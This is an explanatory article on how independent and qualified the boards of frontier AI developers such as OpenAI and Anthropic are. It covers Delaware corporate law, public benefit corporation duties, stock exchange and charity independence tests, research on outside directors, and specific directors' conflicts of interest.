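# Board independence and qualifications at AI developers

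## What does a board do, and why does its membership matter at an AI developer?

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. Its members appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the strategy and answer for the largest risks, while executives and their staff do the rest. At a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, the largest risks include harm to people who have never dealt with the company. Outsiders therefore argue about how free the directors are of ties that could bias them (their independence) and how much they understand of what the company is building (their qualifications). The argument became very public in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned to the job within days.

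OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so most of the rules below come from Delaware law.

### What the board decides and what it leaves to management

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board either manages the company's business itself or directs the people who do, unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. Any large company works the second way. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language account of the law, lists long-term plans and the hiring and firing of executive officers as board decisions. Some major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's. Management normally handles day-to-day matters such as staffing, pricing and product design.

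The statute lets each company choose who decides whether to release a new AI model, and in practice it has mostly been the chief executive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the written safety policies of 12 developers, found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three of them. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% on that item. Counting Anthropic as the third is generous, since it scored 25% because its board approved the safety policy and received reports but had no designated risk committee. Anthropic has since set one up, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported from the company's filing for a stock market listing. These grades are for documents, so a board could be more or less active than its score suggests.

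Directors act as a group, and no single director can order anything unless the board has delegated that power. By default, a majority of the seats makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can pass a decision.

Boards do much of their work in committees. A board can hand a subject such as audit, executive pay or safety to a committee of one or more directors, which can exercise the board's full powers on that subject as far as the board's resolution or the bylaws allow. The committee can't change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a stockholder vote. You can tell little about a committee's power from its name. Two directors on a "safety committee" might be able to stop a product launch, or only to write a memo about it, depending on a resolution that the public may never see.

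### Who chooses the directors

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share. Holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director at any time without giving a reason, though they normally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. In a 2023 statement about its own governance, Anthropic pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock. Investors are therefore the ones who can punish directors, even when the law permits directors to consider other interests.

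In a founder-controlled company, shareholders still elect the board, but the founder has enough votes to decide the result. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder owns 10 that carry ten votes each, while the other 90 carry one vote each. The founder has 100 votes to everyone else's 90, and so decides every election with a tenth of the shares. Stock exchanges call a listed company a "controlled company" when one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors, and they exempt it from some of their independence rules. If the founder is also the chief executive, the directors who are supposed to judge the chief executive keep their seats only as long as the chief executive wants them to.

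According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that runs the business, and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special voting rights, not from the Foundation's stake, which was 26% when the current structure took effect in October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, notes that two thirds of the company's shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. At the October 2025 stakes, and assuming one vote per share, that would take about 90% of the shares the Foundation doesn't hold. The larger weakness is that the people appointing the company's directors are mostly those directors themselves. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review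 of the first year, counted 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sat on the company's.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of stock that carries no economic rights but generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders control most other votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trust may also need approval to fill the seat that gives it a majority. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's summary that warrants some caution, reports that the trust fills three of seven seats outright and needs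 the consent of the board's nominating committee for a fourth.

Neither the Foundation nor the trust manages its company from day to day. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic's trustees could not dismiss the chief executive if they lost confidence in him. They would have to replace directors and hope that the new board dismissed him. The power to choose directors is real but slow to take effect, and a company can release a model in less time than it takes to find new directors.

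### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe the company and its stockholders two basic duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, by critically reading whatever is material to the decision. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. The duty of care is much harder to enforce. Courts find a breach of it only where directors were grossly negligent, and even then a charter can free them from paying damages, which it cannot do for breaches of the duty of loyalty.

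The business judgment rule limits how far courts enforce these duties. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest in a decision, and the board made it with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess it, even if it turned out terribly. This is supposed to suit stockholders, who want companies to take risks. It is less reassuring to someone worried about catastrophic risk, because stockholders probably could not win damages from careful, honest directors who released a dangerous model by mistake.

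The oversight duty partly fills this gap. Directors must set up a system that informs them of the company's central risks, and must then pay attention to what it reports. Delaware treats this as part of the duty of loyalty, so a charter can't waive it. The State of Delaware describes the oversight duty mainly in terms of legal compliance. Directors must make good-faith efforts to see that the company has policies for obeying the laws that apply to it, and must monitor whether senior management follows them. A board could satisfy that version of the duty and still learn little about dangers that no law yet covers, which include many of the dangers from AI.

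All of this assumes that stockholders' interests come first. OpenAI Group and Anthropic have both modified that priority by becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form of for-profit company that Delaware created in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, PBC directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. In Anthropic's charter, that benefit is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

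On the evidence so far, the balancing duty doesn't constrain directors much. A director meets it if the decision is informed, disinterested (the director has no personal financial stake in it) and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve. Directors owe no duty to the public beneficiaries, so a member of the public who thinks the balance is wrong can't sue. Stockholders can sue, but only if together they own at least 2% of the company. The Foundation's 26% of OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, so a 2% stake would have been worth around $10 billion. After a stock market listing, the stockholders suing need to own only 2% of the company or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

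A Delaware court considered the duty in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies, was short of cash and accepted a rescue deal that let two of its lenders convert debt into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 at its last funding round in 2021. The deal could have raised the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of three directors that had approved it, arguing that they hadn't looked hard enough for a better deal. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must try to get the best price reasonably available. The judge held that this rule does not govern PBC directors and dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had complained only about price, and never claimed that the committee had failed to inform itself about the company's mission or the other people affected. The law firm Cooley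 cautions in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) that the directors won because nobody accused them of failing to balance these interests, not because their records showed that they had.

PBC status gives a board good legal cover whether or not it chooses to delay a profitable model for the public's sake. Anthropic gave this as a reason for adding the trust, saying that the PBC form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public or give them any incentive to weigh it.

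A nonprofit parent lets state attorneys general enforce the mission, because a charity's directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose and attorneys general can take them to court over it. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained a term requiring the company's own directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. On other decisions, those directors balance the mission with other interests as usual.

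### Why outsiders, and why AI makes it harder

A board decides whether the chief executive is doing well, what to pay them and whether their big plans are good ones. The case for including outsiders is that these judgments should not be left only to the chief executive and people whose jobs depend on the chief executive. Delaware courts encourage directors who have a conflict of interest to bring in impartial decision-makers, and if most of a board has a stake in a deal, the directors generally have to prove that the deal was fair. The usual objection to outsiders, also a good one, is that they know less about the business, have other jobs and get most of their information from the managers they are supposed to be checking.

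At a frontier AI developer both sides of that argument get stronger.

In a 2023 statement, Anthropic argued that the larger a company's externalities are, the less the default rules of corporate governance will protect the public. An externality is a cost that a transaction imposes on someone who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company or walk away, but the general public has no contract with it and so no way to charge for a risk. Anthropic expected the externalities of AI to be unusually large, up to and including threats to humanity as a whole. The company was explaining its own governance design, and it also maintained that safety and profit mostly go together from day to day, but the argument applies equally to its competitors. If stockholders bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster, a board that faithfully serves them will take too much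 risk.

To judge whether a model is safe to release, a director has to rely on technical tests that the company's own staff designed, ran and wrote up. Directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers have full legal protection. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, gives an example of how much control management can have over this evidence. OpenAI had proposed that the industry set safety limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published its own models' scores. The scores came from OpenAI's internal code, and nobody outside could verify them. Directors can ask for more than outsiders can, but they have to know what to ask for, and the same staff would use the same code to answer them.

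Formal rights to information help only up to a point. Anthropic's trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers. The company may refuse on certain grounds, including customer confidentiality and clearly unreasonable expense.

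Whether a director is independent, whether they are competent, and whether they have the power to act are separate questions, though people who argue about AI boards often conflate them. A retired executive with no ties to the company may be independent but unable to follow a safety evaluation. The company's head of research could follow it easily but would be evaluating their own work. Someone with both independence and knowledge may have no vote where the decision is made. Paul Christiano, for example, led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems act as people intend, and the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board in September 2026. Few people are better qualified, but whether a former employee counts as independent depends on the test used. He has a seat on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model, but he is a non-voting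 observer on the board of the company that builds the models.

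## When does the law call a director independent, and does independence help?

Under American law, whether a former employee such as Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, is an independent director depends on who is judging. A stock exchange would count the years since he left. A Delaware judge would consider the question only if somebody sued over a board decision, and would then examine his ties to whoever had a stake in it. A charity regulator would mainly consider whether the charity was paying him.

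### Stock exchange rules

The current exchange rules date from the aftermath of the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. The New York Stock Exchange proposed its version to help restore investor confidence, according to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2003). Most listed companies must have a majority of independent directors, and only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit, executive pay and board nominations. These rules don't bind unlisted companies, so a private AI developer can choose its own test of independence.

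Under the NYSE rule, 303A.02, the board must first decide that the director has no "material relationship" with the company. It is supposed to consider commercial, legal, charitable and family ties, among others, including those of any organisation the director belongs to. Some ties then disqualify a director whatever the board thinks:

- The director worked for the company within the last three years, or an immediate family member was one of its executive officers in that time.
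- The director or an immediate family member received more than $120,000 directly from the company in any twelve months of the last three years, leaving out directors' fees and pensions.
- The director works for another business, or an immediate family member is an executive officer there, and its payments to or from the company in any of the last three fiscal years came to more than $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater.
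- The director has certain ties to the company's auditor, or has recently been an executive at a firm where one of the company's own executives helped to set pay.

Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft list their shares, has a similar test in Rule 5605. It has the same three-year period and $120,000 limit, but it limits business payments differently. On either exchange, Christiano's old job would have stopped disqualifying him in 2024.

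The NYSE raised its limit from $100,000 to $120,000 in 2008 to match the amount at which the SEC makes companies disclose deals with insiders, as Hamilton (2008) recorded on a securities-law blog. The limit, which has not changed since, was not based on a judgment about how much money it takes to sway a director. For a senior AI researcher, $120,000 is a small sum, but a director who received $130,000 in consulting fees two years ago fails the test.

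A director who owns $500 million of the company's stock can pass the New York Stock Exchange's independence test. The exchange says its concern is independence from management, so even a large shareholding doesn't disqualify a director by itself. That makes sense if a director's job is to protect shareholders from a lazy or greedy chief executive, because a large shareholder has a strong incentive to do so. The test is much less suited to keeping a company from releasing something dangerous for profit.

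The NYSE's payment limit also doesn't count gifts to tax-exempt organisations. An AI developer could therefore fund most of the budget of a research charity whose head sits on the developer's board without breaching the limit. The board would still have to consider the relationship under the general test, and the company would have to disclose large gifts to a charity where an independent director is an executive officer.

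Whether a director counts as independent can depend on the exchange. Suppose a director of an AI developer with $40 billion in revenue also runs a firm with $2 billion in revenue, and that firm pays the developer $50 million a year for access to its models. The NYSE limits such payments to 2% of the revenue of the director's firm, whichever way the money flows. That limit is $40 million here, so the director is not independent. Nasdaq limits them to 5% of the recipient's revenue, or $200,000 if that is more. The developer is the recipient, so the limit is $2 billion and the payments do not disqualify the director.

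| Who pays the $50 million | NYSE limit | Nasdaq limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The director's firm pays the developer | $40 million: exceeded | $2 billion: not exceeded |
| The developer pays the director's firm | $40 million: exceeded | $100 million: not exceeded |

So the NYSE automatically bars someone from counting as independent whom Nasdaq does not, though the board of a Nasdaq-listed company must still conclude that the relationship wouldn't interfere with the director's judgment. In the first row, the director's firm could spend its entire revenue on the developer's models without exceeding the Nasdaq limit. The NYSE rule is stricter here but easy to avoid, because it covers only the director's current employer, and this bar no longer applies once the director leaves the firm.

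The NYSE excuses controlled companies from having a majority of independent directors and from having independent nominating and pay committees, provided that they disclose their use of the exemption. They must still have an audit committee of at least three members, all of them independent once the phase-in after listing ends. That committee's required work is mostly about financial statements, auditors and legal compliance, so its members would be good at judging AI risk only by chance.

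The exemption leaves minority shareholders with less protection and does nothing for the public, though its defenders usually argue that a majority owner can look after itself. Anthropic is one developer for which this matters, because its co-founders hold a narrow majority of the general vote.

### How Delaware judges look at a director's ties

Delaware courts assess whether a director could be impartial about a particular decision, rather than whether the director is independent in general. The question often arises after a stockholder sues executives or directors on the company's behalf. Because such a claim belongs to the company, the stockholder must normally ask the board to bring it before suing. A court excuses this step, called demand, unless a majority of the directors could consider the request impartially. That question determines whether many suits can proceed, long before a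 court considers whether the defendants did anything wrong.

*In re Oracle* (2003) shows that a judge can look well beyond financial ties when deciding whether directors are independent. Oracle had set up a committee of two Stanford professors to investigate insider-trading claims against several of its directors, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison. Neither professor depended on Ellison for a living. But one of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught a member of the committee. Another accused director was a generous Stanford donor, and Ellison had given money to the university and discussed giving much more. The judge refused to let the committee end the lawsuit. He thought people might find it hard to accuse a colleague and their university's benefactors of serious wrongdoing, even if their own pay wasn't at stake.

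A year later, in *Beam v. Stewart*, the state's highest court was much less willing to infer bias from social ties. Martha Stewart held about 94% of the votes in her company, and a stockholder argued that some of its directors were too friendly with her to consider suing her. They moved in the same circles and had been to the same wedding. The court held that ordinary friendship was not enough, and that the stockholder needed facts suggesting that a director would rather risk their own reputation than the relationship with Stewart.

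These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the burden of proof differed. Oracle's committee had to prove its own independence. The stockholder in *Beam* had to give reasons to doubt the directors' independence before getting access to most of the evidence, and directors rarely put in writing that they are afraid to upset the chief executive.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a deadly listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell, the stockholder gave enough reason to doubt that the board could impartially decide whether to sue. The lower court had ruled that the complaint needed to cast doubt on one more director. The higher court found that it had done so for W.J. Rankin, a former chief financial officer who had worked at Blue Bell for 28 years and owed his career to the family that ran it. The family had also led a fundraising campaign that got a college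 building named after him. Rankin had once voted against the chief executive, a member of that family, on whether to split the roles of chief executive and chairman, but the court did not think this proved that he could impartially decide whether to sue the chief executive.

For AI developers, this approach has a large advantage over the exchange rules because a judge can consider past mentorships, donations and help with a director's career. Such ties are common in a small field where many of the experts have worked or studied together. The disadvantage is that nobody knows whether a director counts as independent until a court decides, which requires an expensive lawsuit.

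### The 2025 statute

In March 2025, Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) moved Delaware law much of the way from the judges' approach to the exchanges'. It passed the state senate 20 to 0 and the house 32 to 7. According to Neff, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*, legislators were responding to controversial decisions by the Court of Chancery, the state's business court. Potter Anderson (2026), a law firm that represented the state in the later court case, adds that there were concerns that companies would move their legal home elsewhere and Delaware would lose their fees.

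Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, as SB 21 amended it, a director is disinterested in a transaction if they are not a party to it, have no material interest in it, and have no material relationship with anyone who has such an interest. For a director, a material relationship is one that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. This part of the definition resembles the old case law.

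A court must now presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in any transaction to which they aren't a party, if the board has found that the director meets the exchange's independence criteria. If the deal involves a controlling stockholder, the director must also meet those criteria as applied to the controller instead of the company, so someone who had recently been on a controlling founder's personal payroll would not qualify. A stockholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". That an interested person nominated or voted for the director is not, by itself, evidence of bias.

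SB 21 also made it easier for controlling stockholders to do deals with their own companies. Delaware courts used to review such deals for fairness unless both an independent committee and the minority stockholders had approved them. Either approval is now enough, except when the controller is taking the company private. The committee needs at least two members, and the board must have judged each of them disinterested. The Delaware Supreme Court said in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) that a court that disagrees with the board about one member must still respect the committee's decision if most of the members it considers independent approved it.

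That case tested whether the statute was valid. Clearway, a listed energy company, had bought an asset related to an Idaho wind project from its majority stockholder for $117 million. Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder, sued over the price six weeks after SB 21 became law. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) recorded that a committee had approved the deal and that Clearway's board had found the committee's members independent under NYSE standards. According to the higher court, most of the board had conflicts. Stockholders did not vote on the deal.

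Rutledge argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's power to provide remedies for disloyalty, and had wiped out existing claims by applying the law to past deals. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments. The legislature may not remove part of the Court of Chancery's traditional jurisdiction without providing an adequate remedy elsewhere, but the justices held that SB 21 had not removed any, because stockholders could still bring the same claims in the same court, though under rules less favourable to them. The justices described the new presumption about directors but did not rule on it separately, because the questions before them concerned the approval procedures and their retroactive effect.

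The first decision to apply the presumption was *Ayers v. Foley*, on 15 June 2026. A stockholder of Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, had challenged pay awards, including a grant of stock to the company's founder and chairman. The parties disputed whether the presumption applied only to the approval procedures in the same section. *Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144* (Ra, 2026) reports that the judge held that it also applies to decisions about whether to excuse demand.

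The judge also partly explained what "substantial" means. *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption* (Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, 2026) says that the significance of the facts matters, not their number, so many trivial ties are not enough. Overlapping board seats, shared investments and other business links with the founder did not overcome the presumption. The National Law Review adds that stockholders will find it harder to argue that a director agreed to one award because of a benefit received in another, which is how a lot of reciprocal favors would work. The judge did let a claim of unjust enrichment proceed against all the directors, and Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened* points out that directors who set their own pay may still have to show that it was fair.

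It is hard to say how *Oracle* would be decided today. The professors' ties to Stanford would probably not have broken an exchange rule, and a court might now start by presuming them disinterested. *Marchand* would probably be decided the same way, because Blue Bell is a private company and the presumption covers only directors of listed ones. Until an AI developer lists its shares, its directors don't get the presumption either, and the older cases still matter a great deal. Once it lists, whether a court treats its directors as disinterested will depend mostly on its own board's finding under the exchange rules.

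The definition of a material interest may matter even more for AI than the presumption does. It excludes any benefit to the corporation or its stockholders generally. Suppose a director owns shares that would gain $50 million in value if the company released a model early. Every other stockholder would gain in proportion, so under the statute's wording the director seems to have no material interest in the release. Delaware's rules are meant to catch directors who gain at the stockholders' expense, and an early release would make the stockholders richer too.

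SB 21 also defines a controlling stockholder partly by the power to elect directors. The OpenAI Foundation therefore appears to be a controlling stockholder of OpenAI Group, despite its minority stake. If so, a deal between the two would be safe from challenge only if it received one of the statute's approvals or was fair.

### Charity rules

The tests for charities are simpler and mainly concern pay. Every year most large American charities file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, and state how many of their voting directors are independent. Under the IRS instructions, a director is not independent if the charity or a related organisation paid them as an officer or employee during the year, or paid them more than $10,000 as a contractor. Reasonable fees for serving on the board don't count. A director is also not independent if they or a family member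 were involved in certain transactions that the charity must report separately, such as loans and large business deals.

This test covers related organisations, so a charity can't make its chief executive independent by having a subsidiary pay the salary. But it covers only a single tax year, so somebody who stopped working for the charity in December could be independent for the whole of the following year, when both stock exchanges would still not count them as independent. A donor can be independent however much they gave. The form only requires disclosure, and the IRS does not require any particular number of independent directors.

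Under section 5227 of California's Corporations Code, no more than 49% of a charity's directors may be "interested persons", which means people whom the charity has paid for services in the previous twelve months, apart from reasonable directors' fees, and their close relatives. On a board of 11, at most five directors may be interested. The law covers California's nonprofit public benefit corporations, which are not the same as Delaware's for-profit public benefit corporations. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so the limit does not apply to it directly, even though California's attorney general has power over its charitable assets.

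Charity law comes closer than the exchange rules to protecting a mission, since a charity has no shareholders to protect, but it still defines conflicts narrowly. The California limit is meant to stop people from voting themselves salaries out of charitable money. A director who takes no salary from the charity but has a fortune invested in AI companies could easily pass it.

### Does independence make companies better?

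Researchers have looked for a benefit from independent directors since at least the 1980s, and on the whole they have not found a general one. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black studied 934 large American companies. They measured independence as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders, and compared it with performance over several years, including profitability and stock returns. Companies that did badly tended to add independent directors afterwards, but Bhagat and Black found no sign that this helped. Companies with more independent boards did no better than others.

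Dan Dalton and colleagues had reached much the same result in a 1998 meta-analysis of 54 studies of board composition, containing 159 samples. They found little evidence that board composition was systematically related to financial performance.

Independent directors could benefit companies even if the correlation between board independence and performance is near zero. If struggling companies hire independent directors, those directors will look useless even if they are doing some good. Renée Adams, Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach stressed this problem in their survey of the field, *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (2010). Companies choose their boards for reasons connected with their performance, so comparing boards with results does not show which caused which.

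*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, partly avoids these problems by studying rules introduced after the accounting scandals. The rules forced some American companies to add outside directors, while companies that already complied could carry on as before, so boards changed for a reason that had little to do with each company's prospects. Adding outsiders improved performance where they could easily learn about the business and worsened it where information was hard to get.

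This is probably the most useful result for thinking about AI developers, but it doesn't show that outsiders will do harm at a company whose main product even its own staff don't fully understand. The study measured how hard it was for outsiders to learn about a company by how many stock analysts followed it, how much they disagreed and how wrong their profit forecasts were. A famous AI developer might have dozens of analysts following it once it listed, and so count as easy to learn about, while its directors had no idea whether its safety tests were any good. The finding supports giving outside directors better information more than it supports leaving them out.

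Some evidence suggests that independent directors matter for particular jobs. Weisbach found in a 1988 study of 367 NYSE companies that boards dominated by outsiders were more likely than others to replace a chief executive after poor performance. *The Value of Independent Directors* (2010), by Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen, found that share prices fell by 0.85% on average when independent directors died suddenly. Sudden deaths are close to random, which makes this better evidence than most, but the fall in price reflects what investors believed the directors were worth, not what they had achieved.

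None of these studies could have detected an effect on rare catastrophes. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and an independent board halved that risk, a researcher would need about 4,700 company-years of data with independent boards and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Ten developers would take about 940 years to produce that much data. Halving the risk would be well worth doing, and the lack of evidence for such an effect is almost no reason to doubt that it exists.

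These studies also measure success by profits and share prices, a problem that more data wouldn't fix. If a board prevents harm to strangers by delaying a profitable model, the delay counts as worse performance and the prevented harm isn't measured.

Something like this may have happened in the financial crisis. *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (2012), by David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos, compared 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis. Part of the paper's explanation is that these boards had raised more new capital from investors, which cost existing shareholders money and made the firms' creditors safer. The independent boards had failed by the usual measure of shareholder returns, but a depositor, or a taxpayer who might have to pay for a bailout, could reasonably have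 preferred them.

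## Independent of whom, when the company has a mission?

The people who founded OpenAI in 2015 were more worried about investors than about managers. They made it a nonprofit so that it could develop AI for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Kahn (2019) recalled this aim in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* after Microsoft had invested $1 billion. Stock exchange rules address the opposite worry, that directors will be too lenient with managers at the shareholders' expense.

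At an AI developer, managers and shareholders may both gain from releasing a model early while the public bears the risk. A company with a public mission therefore needs directors who are independent of the company's profits as well as its management. Ordinary tests of director independence barely cover independence from profit.

### Managers and investors

The exchange tests work best for identifying ties to management, but they cover only past ties, and a director may also want something from management in the future.

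OpenAI appointed Fidji Simo to its board in March 2024, while she was running the grocery delivery company Instacart. In May 2025 it announced that she would become its chief executive of applications, reporting to Altman, whom she had been overseeing as a director. She has since left the board. An outside director who hopes for an executive job has a reason not to annoy the chief executive, but could pass the exchange tests until they started work. No public evidence suggests that the prospect of a job affected anything Simo did on the board, and OpenAI treated her time as a director as a qualification for the post. A rule against hiring recent directors would prevent the problem, but it would also have kept OpenAI from hiring an executive it wanted.

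Ties to investors mostly don't count against a director's independence under the exchange tests, because the tests exist to protect investors. When Anthropic gave its trust the power to choose directors, it also created a seat for investors to fill, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025) listed an investor, Yasmin Razavi, on the same board as Hastings, whom the trust had picked. Both could count as independent under the tests, although Razavi comes from a firm that invests for a return. This tie is one of the less worrying ones, because the other directors know about it and can allow for it.

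### The share price

A director with no connection to any investor can still want the share price to rise. Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold between 241 million and 246 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and two of them are directors. Those two fail the stock exchanges' independence tests because they are executives, not because they own shares.

The OpenAI Foundation has this problem as an institution, even if none of its outside directors owns shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) valued the foundation's holding at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more. The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year. A 10% fall in the share price would have cut the value of its equity by about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away. Its directors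 could sincerely believe that delaying a model would take money from good causes. Ordinary independence tests don't count that as a conflict of interest, because the money belongs to the charity.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A warrant is a sensible way to give a charity a share of enormous profits, but it also rewards the charity for gambling. Suppose OpenAI could choose between a cautious plan that would multiply the share price by eight and a reckless one with an even chance of multiplying it by 16 or reducing it to zero. The Foundation's ordinary shares would be worth the same on average under either plan, but the warrant would pay nothing under the cautious plan and could pay a great deal under the reckless one.

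### Customers, suppliers and rivals

When a director also runs another company, the stock exchanges' independence tests count payments between the two companies but have no specific rule about whether they compete. American antitrust law bars people from serving as directors or officers of two competing corporations, with exceptions where the overlap is small. But that law is meant to protect competition, and it wouldn't stop a director from investing in a rival.

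Adam D'Angelo has been on OpenAI's board since 2018 and runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Quora owns Poe, an app that gives users access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI, and lets them build their own. On 6 November 2023 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT users could build custom chatbots too. Eleven days later D'Angelo and three other directors dismissed Altman, and some observers suspected a connection.

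After returning to OpenAI, Altman wrote on X that D'Angelo had always been open about the potential conflict, had withdrawn from decisions when appropriate and had offered to leave the board. He added that OpenAI found it helpful to have a large customer on the board. Altman had more reason than anyone to complain, so his defense of D'Angelo is better evidence than the usual corporate statement of confidence, though he was also trying to make peace with a board that had just taken him back.

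If OpenAI were listed, Quora's payments could disqualify D'Angelo as independent under the New York Stock Exchange's limit but almost certainly not under Nasdaq's. On either exchange, the board would have to judge for itself whether the rivalry compromised his independence.

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair since November 2023, co-founded Sierra that same year. Sierra sells AI agents that handle customer service and builds them partly on OpenAI's models, while OpenAI sells businesses its own tools for making agents. Taylor has said that he recuses himself from decisions where the two companies' interests overlap. The more OpenAI sells agents to businesses, the more of its strategy falls into that overlap, and the less Taylor can do as chair.

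Taylor may also have a less common conflict of interest. According to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, some shareholders have privately suggested him as Altman's successor. Taylor has publicly supported Altman, but a director who might become chief executive has a personal interest in how the board judges the current one.

Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined OpenAI's board in January 2025, runs Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm owned by BlackRock. In October 2025, a group that included the firm agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. OpenAI buys so much computing power that its plans can affect the value of Aligned's data centres even if it never rents one. The exchange tests cover payments to a director's employer. They might not cover a contract with a company that the employer's funds own, and they don't cover a general rise in demand for data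 centres.

OpenAI cited Ogunlesi's experience in infrastructure and finance as a reason to appoint him, and it classes him as independent. A company that spends this much on data centres does need a director who understands them, and most people who understand them have money invested in them. But OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't tell which contracts he would have to recuse himself from.

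In July 2026 OpenAI added two more serving chief executives to its board, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. OpenAI has described both banks as customers. The banks' payments to OpenAI are probably too small to bias anyone who runs a large bank. Neither man could plausibly be called a rival, and the more practical concern is how much time they have for OpenAI.

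Some of the commercial pressure on a board comes from sources other than its directors. OpenAI told prospective investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. Microsoft also owns about 27% of OpenAI Group and has named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report since 2024. OpenAI's spokesperson called the warning a standard legal disclosure and said Microsoft would remain a critical partner.

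*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that Microsoft and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace got Altman reinstated in 2023 against the nonprofit board's decision. A test of directors' ties would miss such influence by Microsoft, which has no director on OpenAI's board. Anthropic gives its strategic business partners mostly non-voting stock, which keeps them out of board elections but doesn't reduce the company's dependence on its suppliers.

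### Appointers, governments and movements

Directors may also want to please whoever can reappoint them, and ordinary independence tests mostly don't cover this. At Anthropic the dependence is partly deliberate, since the trust is there to remove directors who neglect the mission. Whether that helps depends on who influences the trust and the rest of the board. Anthropic says its trustees are independent of management and investors, and that they choose their own successors in consultation with the company. But The Standard reports that Anthropic is using its exemption as a controlled company to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating committee, so she will help choose some of the people who oversee her.

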